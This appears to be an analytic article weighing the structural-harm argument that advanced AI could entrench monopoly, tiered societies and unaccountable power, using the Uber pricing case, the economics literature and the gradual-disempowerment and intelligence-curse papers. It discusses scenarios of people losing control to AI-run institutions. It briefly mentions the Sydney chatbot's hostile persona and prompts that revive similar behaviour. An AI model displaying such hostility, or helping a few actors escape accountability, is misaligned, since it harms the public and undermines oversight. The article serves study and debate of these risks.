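# Monopoly, Stratification and Unaccountable Power as Risks of Advanced AI: The Structural-Harm Argument and Its Critics

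## The argument and the terms it needs

The structural-harm argument holds that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can entrench monopolies, sort people into fixed tiers and let powerful firms and governments avoid answering for their decisions, even if every AI system does exactly what its operators want. It belongs to a wider body of work on structural risk, meaning harm that comes from the incentives and the distribution of power around a technology rather than from a single malfunction or malicious user. Some critics think the argument's proponents overstate the harms. Others accept many of the harms but see them as ordinary problems for competition, tax and administrative law.

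### A case in which nothing malfunctions

Uber drivers' pay in the United Kingdom shows the pattern on a small scale. When Uber started there, it set fares by trip distance and duration and kept a fixed percentage, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic" pricing in London. An algorithm now calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on location, time, the probability of cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Drivers cannot see in the app what the passenger paid, and Uber bars them from asking.

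*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compared pay before and after the change, using data from 258 drivers and 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. In the year after the change, passengers paid more and Uber's median cut rose, with the company keeping as much as half the fare on some trips. Drivers spent more unpaid time waiting for jobs, and most earned less per hour, though a small number earned more. The University of Oxford (2025), where the researchers work, reported that real hourly income before operating costs fell from over £22 to just over £19. Uber had already responded to press reports of very high cuts, saying that such figures did not hold over a whole week and that its average share had been stable for years.

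The evidence is limited because the drivers were volunteers who came through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, and because a before-and-after comparison cannot by itself separate the algorithm's effects from those of other market changes in 2023. But the dispute is about an algorithm that set prices and pay as Uber built it to do, not one that malfunctioned.

A driver acting alone can do little to object. Drivers can refuse a trip, but they cannot check how Uber split the fare, and since December 2024 the app has shown only a weekly average of the company's share. The researchers had their data only because data protection law entitles people to a copy of what a company holds on them. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Worker Info Exchange's international arm filed a collective action in Amsterdam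 for drivers in seven European countries, claiming that affected UK drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. The action covers about 241,000 drivers and alleges that Uber uses each driver's history to predict the lowest pay they will accept, according to *241 000 шофьори на Uber съдят компанията*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The Insider's *Водители Uber подали в суд первый в своем роде иск* quotes one London driver's account of an offer of £23 for a job for which the app had offered a colleague £27. Uber denies that individual behaviour enters the calculation and attributes such gaps to GPS data, promotions and testing.

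So "unable to object" is too strong for this case, and "unable to object for three and a half years" is more accurate. The system is also a pricing algorithm, far less capable than the most advanced AI. It illustrates the kind of harm the argument is about but provides little evidence of how large such harm could become.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

The vocabulary for cases like this goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Policy discussion at the time tended to sort AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that a person used AI unethically, for instance to make deepfakes for political disruption. An accident meant that a system behaved in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misread its surroundings and crashed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes, and so lead policymakers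 to look for a culprit or a faulty part.

They proposed to look at structure as well, which in social science means the environment and incentives within which people act. They distinguished structure from agency by imagining that one agent had behaved differently. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have made the harm much less likely, "accident" or "misuse" describes it well enough. In many situations, though, the risk would stay about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. They also used the example of the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables pushed governments towards fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. On this account, the railways contributed to the war by running as designed, though historians still dispute how much they contributed.

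AI can change the incentives people face, and existing incentives can also affect how people build AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the second effect with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. At the time, the chief executive was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

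Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 essay mentions monopoly and the replacement of workers in only one sentence, and its main examples of AI changing incentives are nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict. Both claims are conditional in the essay, though not in the structural-harm argument. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that markets may become monopolistic if AI leads to increasing returns to scale (a cost advantage that grows with the size of the firm), and that workers may lose their jobs if AI makes it more attractive to substitute capital for labour.

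### The complaint about the category

Zwetsloot and Dafoe had offered a perspective to use alongside the other two, but many readers treated it as a third category, and its boundaries proved hard to define. Clarke (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post written with Jess Whittlestone, pointed out that any risk can be viewed in terms of incentives, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. In the 2018 crash, for example, the engineers faced bad incentives and also made a bad decision. In a later comment under the post, Clarke added that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often in combination, and that labelling each case by whichever cause "mostly" applies adds confusion because nobody knows what "mostly" means.

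Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, worried instead that the word "accident" excuses developers who should have known better. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied that "structural" is the word that excuses people, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger conceded that this was a good point but still thought "structural" was often the truer description. Shah's objection is relevant to the Uber case, because Uber chose the pricing system and chose to keep the fare from its drivers, and calling the result structural should not obscure those choices.

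Two years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Dafoe among its authors, kept structural risks as one of four areas. It also kept the test, defining these risks as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that a change in one person's behaviour, or in one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. The paper added that the four areas overlap and do not cover everything. It set structural risks aside because they often call for new norms or institutions, which are much harder for an AI developer to supply than a technical fix.

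The test gives a mixed result when applied to Uber. Uber could show drivers the fare tomorrow without anyone else's consent, so disclosure depends on the conduct of one firm. But any platform that can estimate what a driver will accept has a reason to offer no more than that, and a platform that offered more would have higher costs than its rivals, so the downward pressure on pay would probably outlast a change of management.

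Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, argues that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. If this is right, calling a risk "structural" does little to distinguish it from others, and the argument about monopoly, stratification and unaccountable power has to rest on its particular mechanisms. Risk surveys list these outcomes separately. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes the concentration of power and mass unemployment as "systemic" risks, which no single actor intended. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the centralisation of power is among the risks that 272 experts were asked to rate.

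### Four terms

*Market power* is a firm's ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing its customers to rivals. A platform or employer can have the same kind of power over the people who work for it, which lets it cut pay without losing them. Market power is different from size, so the only pharmacy on an island may have more of it than a very large firm with strong rivals.

The *labour share* is the part of national income that people receive for their work; the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings, software and company shares. Suppose an economy has an income of 100 and workers receive 60 of it. If AI raises the total to 200 and workers receive 80, the labour share drops from 60% to 40%, yet workers are a third better off. Wages can therefore rise while the labour share falls, so anyone who treats the fall as a harm needs a further reason, for example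 that owners' wealth turns into political power.

*Accountability* is the duty of decision-makers to explain themselves to others who can penalise them or overturn their decisions. A weekly average in an app gives drivers a little of the explanation, but the power to act on it lies with a court or a regulator. The Dutch data protection authority used such power shortly before the Amsterdam filing, when it fined Uber nearly €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without enough notice or human control, as 24 Chasa reported. Uber has said it will appeal.

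*Lock-in* is a distribution of power that has become very hard to reverse. Business writers use the word for a customer's difficulty in changing supplier, which is less serious but can contribute to lock-in in the sense used here. A monopoly is not locked in if a court can break it up within a few years, but it might be if its owners also have a say in who sits on the court.

### The premises

Different authors lean on different steps. Put together, the argument runs as follows.

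1. **AI rewards scale.** To train a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) costs a great deal, and to serve one more customer costs little by comparison. The firms with the most customers can spread the cost furthest, and they gain market power.
2. **AI replaces labour.** Where a machine does a job more cheaply than a person, employers buy the machine. Income moves from wages to the owners of capital, and the labour share falls.
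3. **AI removes people whose cooperation power has needed.** Governments have depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and firms on their staff, all of whom could refuse, strike or leak. As machines take over the work, that check weakens, a process that some authors call gradual disempowerment.
4. **These effects reinforce each other.** Profits pay for political influence, influence loosens the rules that limit profits, and people with less income and less leverage are in a worse position to resist either.
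5. **Correction comes too late.** Elections, lawsuits and regulation take years, and by the time they take effect the organisations in question may be too strong, or too necessary, to restrain.

The conclusion is that a small group of owners and officials could gain economic and political power that nobody else can check. Most other people would live in a tiered society, where income, access and rights depend on belonging to a group that is hard to leave.

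None of the premises requires an AI system to malfunction, so technical work that makes these systems more obedient does not answer the argument. If the premise about cooperation is right, such work could make the problem worse, because a clerk or a soldier might refuse an order that a fully obedient system would carry out.

The premises can also fail separately. If AI developers kept competing fiercely, the premise about scale would be false, but twenty rivals could still replace a great many workers. A monopolist could also overcharge for AI in an economy where nearly everyone kept a job. The premise about reinforcement combines these problems into one large one, and it is harder to test than the others. Kilian treats "deleterious feedback loops" as a separate category of structural risk and argues that the interactions are often the main danger. He relies largely on historical cases, such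 as the spread of unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War after one side began it. Such cases show that these loops occur, but not how strong a loop between AI profits and political influence would be.

### Real, large, irreversible

Disputes about the argument often go wrong because people treat three claims as one, namely that the harms are real, large and irreversible. Each claim needs its own evidence. The Oxford study is decent evidence that a harm of this type exists, but it cannot establish that such harms are large across an economy, because it covers one occupation at one company. If anything, what has happened at Uber suggests that such harms can be reversed. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court confirmed, against the company's wishes, that Uber's drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage, and the Amsterdam court may yet rule against the pay system too. But according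 to Binns and colleagues, Uber has complied only partly with the 2021 judgment and still does not pay drivers for time spent waiting.

The claims also call for different responses. Existing agencies can handle harms that are real but modest. If the harms are large but reversible, governments may need new taxes or tougher competition law, but they can wait for better data before choosing. Only irreversibility justifies strong action before there is good evidence, because the harm could not be undone later. The claim of irreversibility also has the least direct support, because the harm it describes has not yet happened. Critics who call the harms overstated mainly dispute their size, while those who call them ordinary regulatory problems mainly dispute their permanence, so a reply to one group may not answer the other.

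The two sides part on five questions:

1. Do AI markets tend towards monopoly, or can rivals and freely downloadable models keep the leading firms in check?
2. If machines come to do most of the work, will incomes depend on who owns the machines?
3. Do the figures on jobs, wages and access to AI so far show the harms that the argument predicts?
4. Does AI let governments and firms escape accountability?
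5. Can laws and courts correct the harms before they become locked in?

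## The case from power that is already concentrated

People who make the structural-harm argument disagree about how capable AI has to become before it does this kind of damage. Economists and critics of the technology industry who hold the political-economy version think AI need not be very capable, because a small group already has much of the wealth and political influence, and that group decides what a strong new technology is for. Some of them regard talk of superhuman machines as a sales pitch.

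### Owners choose the direction

*Artificial Power*, a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, makes the case most bluntly. The institute thinks the industry's present course will harm the public "whether or not the technology even works well". Its argument starts around 2012, when researchers found that existing algorithms improved greatly with more data and computing power. Google, Microsoft and Meta already had both, and the money to hire people who could use them, so the winning method suited firms that were already large. Later challengers needed the same resources and got them from the incumbents. Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. These ties are clearer evidence of dependence than of monopoly, because owning a stake in a company is not the same as controlling it. AI Now also called the boom a bubble, but its case does not depend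 on that forecast, because it expects the owners of data centres to profit even if the AI companies fail.

AI Now's other complaint is that organisations mostly use AI on people who have not chosen it. Employers, banks, courts and immigration agencies pick the systems, and the people those systems assess often cannot see them, opt out or get a mistake corrected. The institute's cases, which span more than a decade, show that this harm occurs, but a collection of bad cases cannot support its stronger claim that AI "consistently" makes ordinary people's lives worse. Social Europe's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* describes a study of customer-support staff in which an AI assistant helped the less experienced most. The article also warns that a few owners of frontier models could become "toll roads across the economy". Wage gaps between workers could therefore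 narrow while the gap between workers and owners grows.

In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that whether higher productivity raises wages depends on which machines people build and who controls them. *On AI and Jobs*, an AI-written summary of a podcast interview with Acemoglu, describes his distinction between "machine usefulness", meaning tools that extend what workers can do, and "machine intelligence", meaning systems that do the work instead. Companies find it easier to make money from machine intelligence, and Acemoglu fears a "two-tiered society" if the gains go mainly to owners and a few highly skilled workers.

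Knowing who controls a technology and what they want from it is not enough to predict who will gain, as the assembly line shows. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, recalls in an essay for Project Syndicate that manufacturers introduced it in 1913 to cut labour costs. It made skilled craftsmen redundant, but it also made unskilled workers far more productive and raised their pay, whereas industrial robots later replaced many unskilled workers. So the design of a machine matters, as Acemoglu and Johnson say, but the owners who installed assembly lines helped unskilled workers without trying to.

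### A shock to an unequal country

In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Paul Krugman (2026) puts less weight on what owners intend and more on the society that AI enters. He asks readers to imagine that AI had arrived in the United States of the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were steeply progressive, the government enforced competition law vigorously, and differences in income and wealth were small by historical standards. He thinks the damage would very likely have been limited. He expects the same technology to do more harm today, because a handful of billionaires have enormous wealth and influence, and wealth is more concentrated than it was in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century.

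The comparison is a thought experiment, and it makes the earlier period look slightly better than it was, since AT&T ran most of the American telephone system as a monopoly throughout. But it clarifies Krugman's claim, which is that the harm from AI depends on how much oligarchy already exists, not that AI creates oligarchy. On this view, the shock could still provoke a political reaction that reduces oligarchy.

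In a later instalment of the series, *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman describes one way this could happen without AI taking anybody's job. Investment in data centres is crowding out investment in housing and factories. Data centres use a lot of capital and employ very few people, so each dollar that moves into them reduces the demand for labour. Wages then grow more slowly or fall, and the labour share drops further. The income that workers lose goes disproportionately to the small number of very rich people who own a large part of the capital.

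Krugman does not expect mass unemployment from this. In June 2026 he described himself as "somewhat less pessimistic" about capital and labour than a few months earlier, and more worried about AI's effect on pay for traditionally valuable skills. His data-centre mechanism also depends on a building boom, so if construction slowed, much of the pressure on wages would ease, regardless of how the finished data centres were used.

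### From profits to rules and back

Krugman calls the concentration of wealth "both a cause and an effect" of policies that favour a tiny elite. Kurz's essay explains how concentrated wealth and such policies might reinforce each other.

Firms that compete on price can all survive on thin profits, but competition to own a new technology leaves only one or a few winners. A winner protects its lead with regular updates, patents and the purchase of rivals, and can then charge more than it could in a competitive market. Kurz separates the resulting monopoly profit from the ordinary return on capital. A retiree with savings earns a return on capital, while the founder of a successful start-up earns mostly monopoly profit. He estimates that monopoly profits reached 31% of American corporate income in the Gilded Age, which he dates from 1870 to 1914, and about 25% since 1981.

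Large firms and very rich people use the profits to buy political influence. They lobby and give to campaigns, and some of them own the channels through which voters get their news. Kurz blames the US Supreme Court for making this easier in 2010, when its *Citizens United* decision let corporations spend freely on elections.

This influence then shapes rules that protect the profits. Kurz's main example is American competition law. From the late 1970s the economist Aaron Director and the legal scholar Robert Bork persuaded judges that the law should protect consumers only from high prices today, not from a monopoly being built slowly. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that charging monopoly prices is lawful unless the firm has also acted against competition. A company that wins its market by innovation can therefore keep its profits, buy up possible challengers and pay for more influence. According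 to Fortune (2026), the economist Joseph Stiglitz also holds that policy systematically favours the already powerful when money dominates politics.

Kurz's account is weakest on the link between influence and rules. Director and Bork won by argument, and Kurz describes a generation of lawyers accepting a bad idea rather than companies buying a law. Businesses had reasons to welcome the idea, and Kurz refers to a large literature on the effect of wealth on policy, but his best example of a rule that protects profits is weak evidence that companies used their profits to get it. AI companies lobby, for instance for more electricity for data centres, though how far their money has shaped AI law is a separate question.

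Kurz's measurements also need care. He calculates that monopoly wealth made up 75% of the value of American shares in 2019, but he counts only tangible assets, such as buildings, equipment and inventory, as a firm's capital. A company that had spent ten years writing good software would have few tangible assets and a high share price, so much of that price would count as monopoly wealth even if the company had strong competitors.

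The loop has been broken before. Between 1895 and 1904 mergers turned more than 2,000 American firms into 157 conglomerates, and nearly every sector had a dominant monopolist. Their wealth did not protect them from Theodore Roosevelt and later Franklin Roosevelt, who enforced competition law against them, and by Kurz's account a long period of shared growth followed. *‘Capitalism has to become more humane’* (Green, 2026), an interview with Kurz about his latest book, reports his view that the United States is living through an extreme case of a pattern that has recurred since industrialisation, which implies that earlier episodes ended. Kurz's history therefore supports the claim that the harm is large much better than the claim that it is irreversible, and his statement that market power becomes "permanent" holds only if governments leave it alone.

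### Lords or monopolists

The French economist Cédric Durand, in a 2020 book, and Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, in *Technofeudalism* (2023), argue that large platforms have moved the economy beyond capitalism, so words such as "monopoly" understate the change. A medieval lord did not need to farm because peasants paid him to use land they could not do without. On this view, Amazon's owners are in a similar position with the businesses that sell through its site. Amazon decides who may trade there and charges fees that sellers have to pay because the customers are there. Economists call this income rent, meaning payment for access to something scarce rather than for producing anything. Varoufakis thinks rent has displaced profit as the main source of wealth. If most businesses came to depend on a few AI models, the owners of those models could charge rent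 to almost the whole economy.

The usual objection is that this is still capitalism, with a lot of market power. The writer Evgeny Morozov argued in 2022 that capitalists have always extracted rents and built monopolies, and that feudal comparisons hide governments' role. Kurz's accounts can include the same payments as monopoly profit. Tholen (2026) analyses AI as a "rentier asset", which earns its return from artificial scarcity and control of access, and treats this as a feature of present-day capitalism.

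The objection seems right. Lords inherited their land and could live on it for generations, whereas AI companies are investing so heavily that, if Krugman is right, they are drawing capital away from housing and factories. If they felt as secure as lords, they would have no reason to spend so much. A seller can also leave Amazon at some loss, while a serf needed permission to leave the manor. The size of that loss matters a great deal, but it is a question of market power, which competition authorities already have methods for assessing. Very little in the structural-harm argument depends on the word "feudal", and a reader who rejects the word can still think that the fees are too high and the owners too powerful.

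### The route upward

In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, the inequality economist Branko Milanović and the historian Nils Gilman (2026) ask who belongs to the top group and how anyone else gets in. They describe a class that is rich from both work and property. Milanović calls this *homoploutia*, from the Greek for "same" and "wealth". Its members are in the top tenth for income from work, for income from capital and overall. About 3% of Americans qualify, compared with less than 1% of Mexicans, and the American share has risen steadily since the early 1980s.

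The combination makes these households very secure, since they still have investments if they lose a job and salaries if the stock market falls. According to Internazionale's *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), an Italian version of the essay, they receive on average about $20,500 a person each year from capital alone, or more than $80,000 for a family of four. About 60% of American households have negligible income from capital. The class passes on its position largely through education. The essay cites the legal scholar Daniel Markovits, who estimates that the richest parents' extra investment in a child by the end of university is equivalent to a $10 million inheritance.

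Credentials also let the class justify its wealth. Its members could say that they were rich because they had studied and made themselves useful, and that others could do the same. That route was narrow and expensive, but it existed. Milanović and Gilman expect AI to change the relationship between capital and labour that supports this arrangement, though they acknowledge unknowns, including how quickly firms will adopt AI and whether it will increase output or only move work from people to machines. In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, Milanović gives an example from his own work. Dictating most of the essay saved him time, but neither dictation nor word processing has led him to produce more essays.

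Their picture implies that if machines take over the work graduates train for, a degree will no longer get people into the top group, while those already there will keep their shares. Those people would also lose salary, and $80,000 would not replace the earnings of two surgeons, but they would have something to live on.

The evidence that mobility was already falling before AI is mixed. Milanović and Gilman write that the rise of this class has matched the fall in mobility between generations almost exactly. Wodtke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Class Mobility in the Era of Rising Inequality*, studied Americans born between 1945 and 1990 and found that overall movement between classes had hardly changed, although it had declined among people from the upper and lower classes and increased in the middle. According to the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the research, the study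 measured movement between occupational classes, and the creation of better jobs now moves fewer people up. The findings on income are gloomier. Schechtl and Torche (2026) report that children from poor families earn less than their counterparts in earlier generations did, with no similar decline among children from rich families. They also find that upward mobility has fallen more where local wealth inequality has grown, though this correlation between places does not prove that one caused the other. Because the structural-harm argument concerns a tiered society, the reduced mobility at the top and bottom matters more to it than the stable average.

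These writers also disagree about who the powerful are. Krugman writes about the top 0.0002% of Americans, fewer than a thousand people, while Milanović and Gilman write about roughly ten million people. AI that cut the pay of lawyers and programmers would enrich Krugman's oligarchs and hurt a good part of the larger class, which might then turn against the oligarchs. On Fortune's (2026) reading of Wall Street research, this harm had not occurred by September 2026. The article dismissed the "vulnerable elite" as a myth and concluded that AI had mostly rewarded people who were already doing well.

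### How much of this is about AI?

Most of the argument does not depend on AI. Billionaires, low taxes on capital and weak competition law would all exist without it. The complaint is also old. Krugman (2025) quotes Woodrow Wilson warning in his 1912 presidential campaign that men big enough to own the government would own it. Milanović himself wrote in *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* (2025), an article for Social Europe, that AI has the same aim as the self-acting mule, a spinning machine of the 1820s, because both replace human labour.

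Some of the evidence that seems most helpful to the argument also suggests that the harm doesn't depend on AI. Fortune attributes near-record profit margins to firms that used AI as an excuse to raise prices while they held wages flat. If so, another excuse might have worked as well. The historian Turchin cites research in which weaker unions, weaker labour standards and new contract terms account for most of the gap that has opened between American productivity and typical pay. That fits the view that power matters more than technology, but it also means that pay fell behind for decades without AI. Kaushik Basu, a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, writes in Mint that a few super-rich people using AI to establish a global dictatorship is a more realistic danger than AI agents running amok, but he proposes a wealth tax, which one could support for reasons unrelated to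 AI.

Krugman would reply that a technology can make a problem much worse without having caused it. That is fair, although his data-centre mechanism would apply to a boom in any industry that employed so few people per dollar invested. AI Now says that AI brings "new dynamics and accelerants", chiefly by making a powerful organisation's choice look like a neutral verdict that nobody can inspect. This adds to the argument, but it concerns accountability more than wealth.

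A better reply is that AI could weaken the kind of opposition that stopped earlier concentrations of power. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* points out that those concentrations provoked workers to organise, as the Knights of Labor did in the nineteenth century, and argues that AI eliminates jobs before the people in them come to see themselves as a class. The spinning mule took over spinners' work, but their children could still become clerks or teachers. AI is moving into those jobs too, so it could limit workers' chances of moving up at the same time as it weakens their opposition. The history does not fit this argument neatly, since by the magazine's own account technology workers were poor at organising long before AI could write code, and the first certified union at a major American technology company dates only from 2022.

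This reply gives AI a role that earlier machines did not have, but it makes the political-economy version a stronger claim than its supporters intended. The reply works only if AI can replace educated workers on a large scale; it is not enough for firms to buy a lot of AI. Without the assumption that AI can replace these workers, the version is still a serious argument, but mainly one about inequality, which higher taxes on wealth and stricter competition law would largely address.

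## The case from the lost bargaining power of ordinary people

The other version of the structural-harm argument assumes that AI will become able to do most work more cheaply than people can. Many of its supporters work on AI or its risks, and they care less than Krugman or Kurz about who is rich today. They think the main reason governments and companies have treated ordinary people as well as they have is that they needed people's cooperation, which let people bargain. If machines met that need, people would lose their bargaining power even if they kept their legal rights.

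Nobody knows when AI will be that capable, or whether it will. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047. In the same survey, the 50% date for automating all occupations was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. The argument can still hold if some jobs remain, but it is much weaker if employers still need most people for something.

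### Six claims about dependence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest account of how people might lose influence without any AI system seizing it. They borrow the word "aligned" from AI research and apply it to whole societies. An economy or a government is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly serve human wishes, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
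2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also run on human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people for long.
3. If they come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where they already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. They affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
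6. If they all drift the same way, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and might end up unable to meet even basic needs.

Most of this argument rests on the claim about dependence, which Kulveit and colleagues illustrate with a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one without anyone having to care about her, because farmers, logistics workers and baristas want to earn a living, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. In the United States, workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If machines did the work, people would lose their main source of income and, unless governments redistributed on an unprecedented scale, much of their influence over what the economy produces.

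Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose bargaining power through ordinary decisions. A company that insists on human oversight would lose business to a faster one that doesn't. An employer has to pay a minimum wage and social security contributions for a person, but has few equivalent costs for an AI system. Students and firms would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, making it harder for people to compete.

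In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people might be richer than they are now, with incomes from shares or government payments, but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In the severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, they could no longer afford necessities because AI operations had outbid them for land and energy. The milder outcome is closer to the structural-harm argument. The severe one requires several further failures, including a government that lets its citizens go without food in a very rich economy.

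Kulveit and colleagues are less sure than proponents of the structural-harm argument that a small group would end up in charge. They take that possibility seriously, but they think the people at the top could also lose control, because AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. Their paper is therefore good support for the claim that most people would lose influence, but weaker support for the claim that a few would keep it.

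The theory is also difficult to test. In the paper's simplified, illustrative model, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. If the real economy behaved like that, good wage figures today would not be reassuring, but almost any figures before the collapse would also be compatible with the theory. The paper does suggest other things to track, such as AI's share of national income, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how complex legislation becomes.

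### How one loss leads to another

The economy, culture and the state influence each other in ways that can keep each in check or do damage. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion influences governments. But as Kulveit and colleagues point out, the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

They argue that a government that raised most of its money from AI profits would lose a financial reason to educate its citizens or keep them healthy. It could also do without many of the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need another AI system to understand them.

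The account of culture is more speculative. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and spread material could weaken that constraint. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in unrelated systems. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm was small. The case shows that machines can help keep a cultural pattern alive, but people shared Sydney because they found it interesting.

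Their most useful idea is what they call a shifted burden. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. People can then live decently, but they rely on the state for their income, and the state no longer needs them for revenue. The government has solved an economic problem by making people's livelihoods depend on its continued goodwill. This is awkward for supporters of the structural-harm argument, because most of them first propose taxing the gains and sharing them out.

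Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. In its account, people passively lose their influence, whereas in history they have often fought back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, and Jedlička thinks this may help them organise. He also doubts that the loss of influence would be "global and permanent", because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

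The criticism is fair, although it does not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and he can imagine people with jobs in the AI economy forming a bloc to defend it against the protesters. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss limits on AI, but they fear that countries that adopted them would fall behind those that did not. Neither paper measures how strong these opposing forces are. The historical cases are a reason to expect a struggle, and so to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline.

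### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies have an incentive to look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the position of those in charge, by voting or by revolt. Good schools and reliable courts make citizens more productive, so a government that relies on income tax gains from providing them. Similarly, technology companies have offered free meals and laundry because skilled engineers were scarce and could go elsewhere.

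A *rentier state* lives mostly on payments for a resource such as oil instead of on taxes from its people, so it has less need of productive citizens. According to Drago and Laine, such states often neglect ordinary people because investing in them brings little gain, and AI would give many more governments the same incentive. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because it keeps improving and does not run out. Oil states also still need people to staff their ministries and armies.

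Their example of teachers shows how this differs from the usual worry about jobs. Teaching jobs depend on somebody paying for the school. Drago and Laine argue that if the government no longer gains from an educated workforce, these jobs could disappear, even if parents always prefer human teachers and AI never becomes better at teaching.

They also propose a test for whether the curse is taking hold, which is unusual in this literature. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. By their figures, oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries begin to rely on AI companies for revenue as oil states rely on oil, that would support the theory. But a rise in company taxes would mean little if the companies paying them still employed millions of people, since the government would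 still have a reason to want those people healthy and trained.

### What oil did to governments

The comparison with oil can be checked against a large body of research, and the results are mixed. Ross's 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. It also linked petroleum, under certain conditions, to the outbreak of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries. In the published version, Ross (2018) writes that most studies are consistent with a resource curse, but that researchers disagree considerably about its causes. This matters because Drago and Laine borrow one proposed cause, that a government can ignore taxpayers if it doesn't need them. If oil keeps dictators in office mainly by paying for a larger police force, the lesson for AI would be different.

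Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found no resource curse. In the version published in 2011, they criticised earlier studies for relying on comparisons between countries over fairly short periods. An oil-rich dictatorship may have been a dictatorship for reasons much older than its oil. Causation may also run backwards, if a bad government drives away every other industry and leaves the country dependent on oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no pattern of countries becoming less democratic, or making less complete transitions to democracy, as they relied more on oil and minerals.

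Ross then went back to the same data with the economist Jørgen Juel Andersen. In *The Big Oil Change*, they accept that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but they find a pronounced curse from about 1980. They argue that foreign companies took most of the profits until governments in developing countries gained control of them during the 1970s, and that oil became an obstacle to democracy once rulers could spend the money. Ross was defending a view he already held, but this claim is narrower than the one Haber and Menaldo attacked.

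If that is right, the effect of AI on a government would depend on where the profits went. A country whose people and firms paid American companies for AI, and whose treasury received little of the money, would resemble an oil producer of the 1950s. Its government would be poorer than it might have been, but it would still depend on taxing its own people, if they had anything left to tax. A country that taxed AI profits heavily would be more like an oil producer of the 1980s. The research therefore gives some support to the worry about shifted burdens, because the tax that protects people's incomes would also create the kind of revenue that has helped autocrats stay in office.

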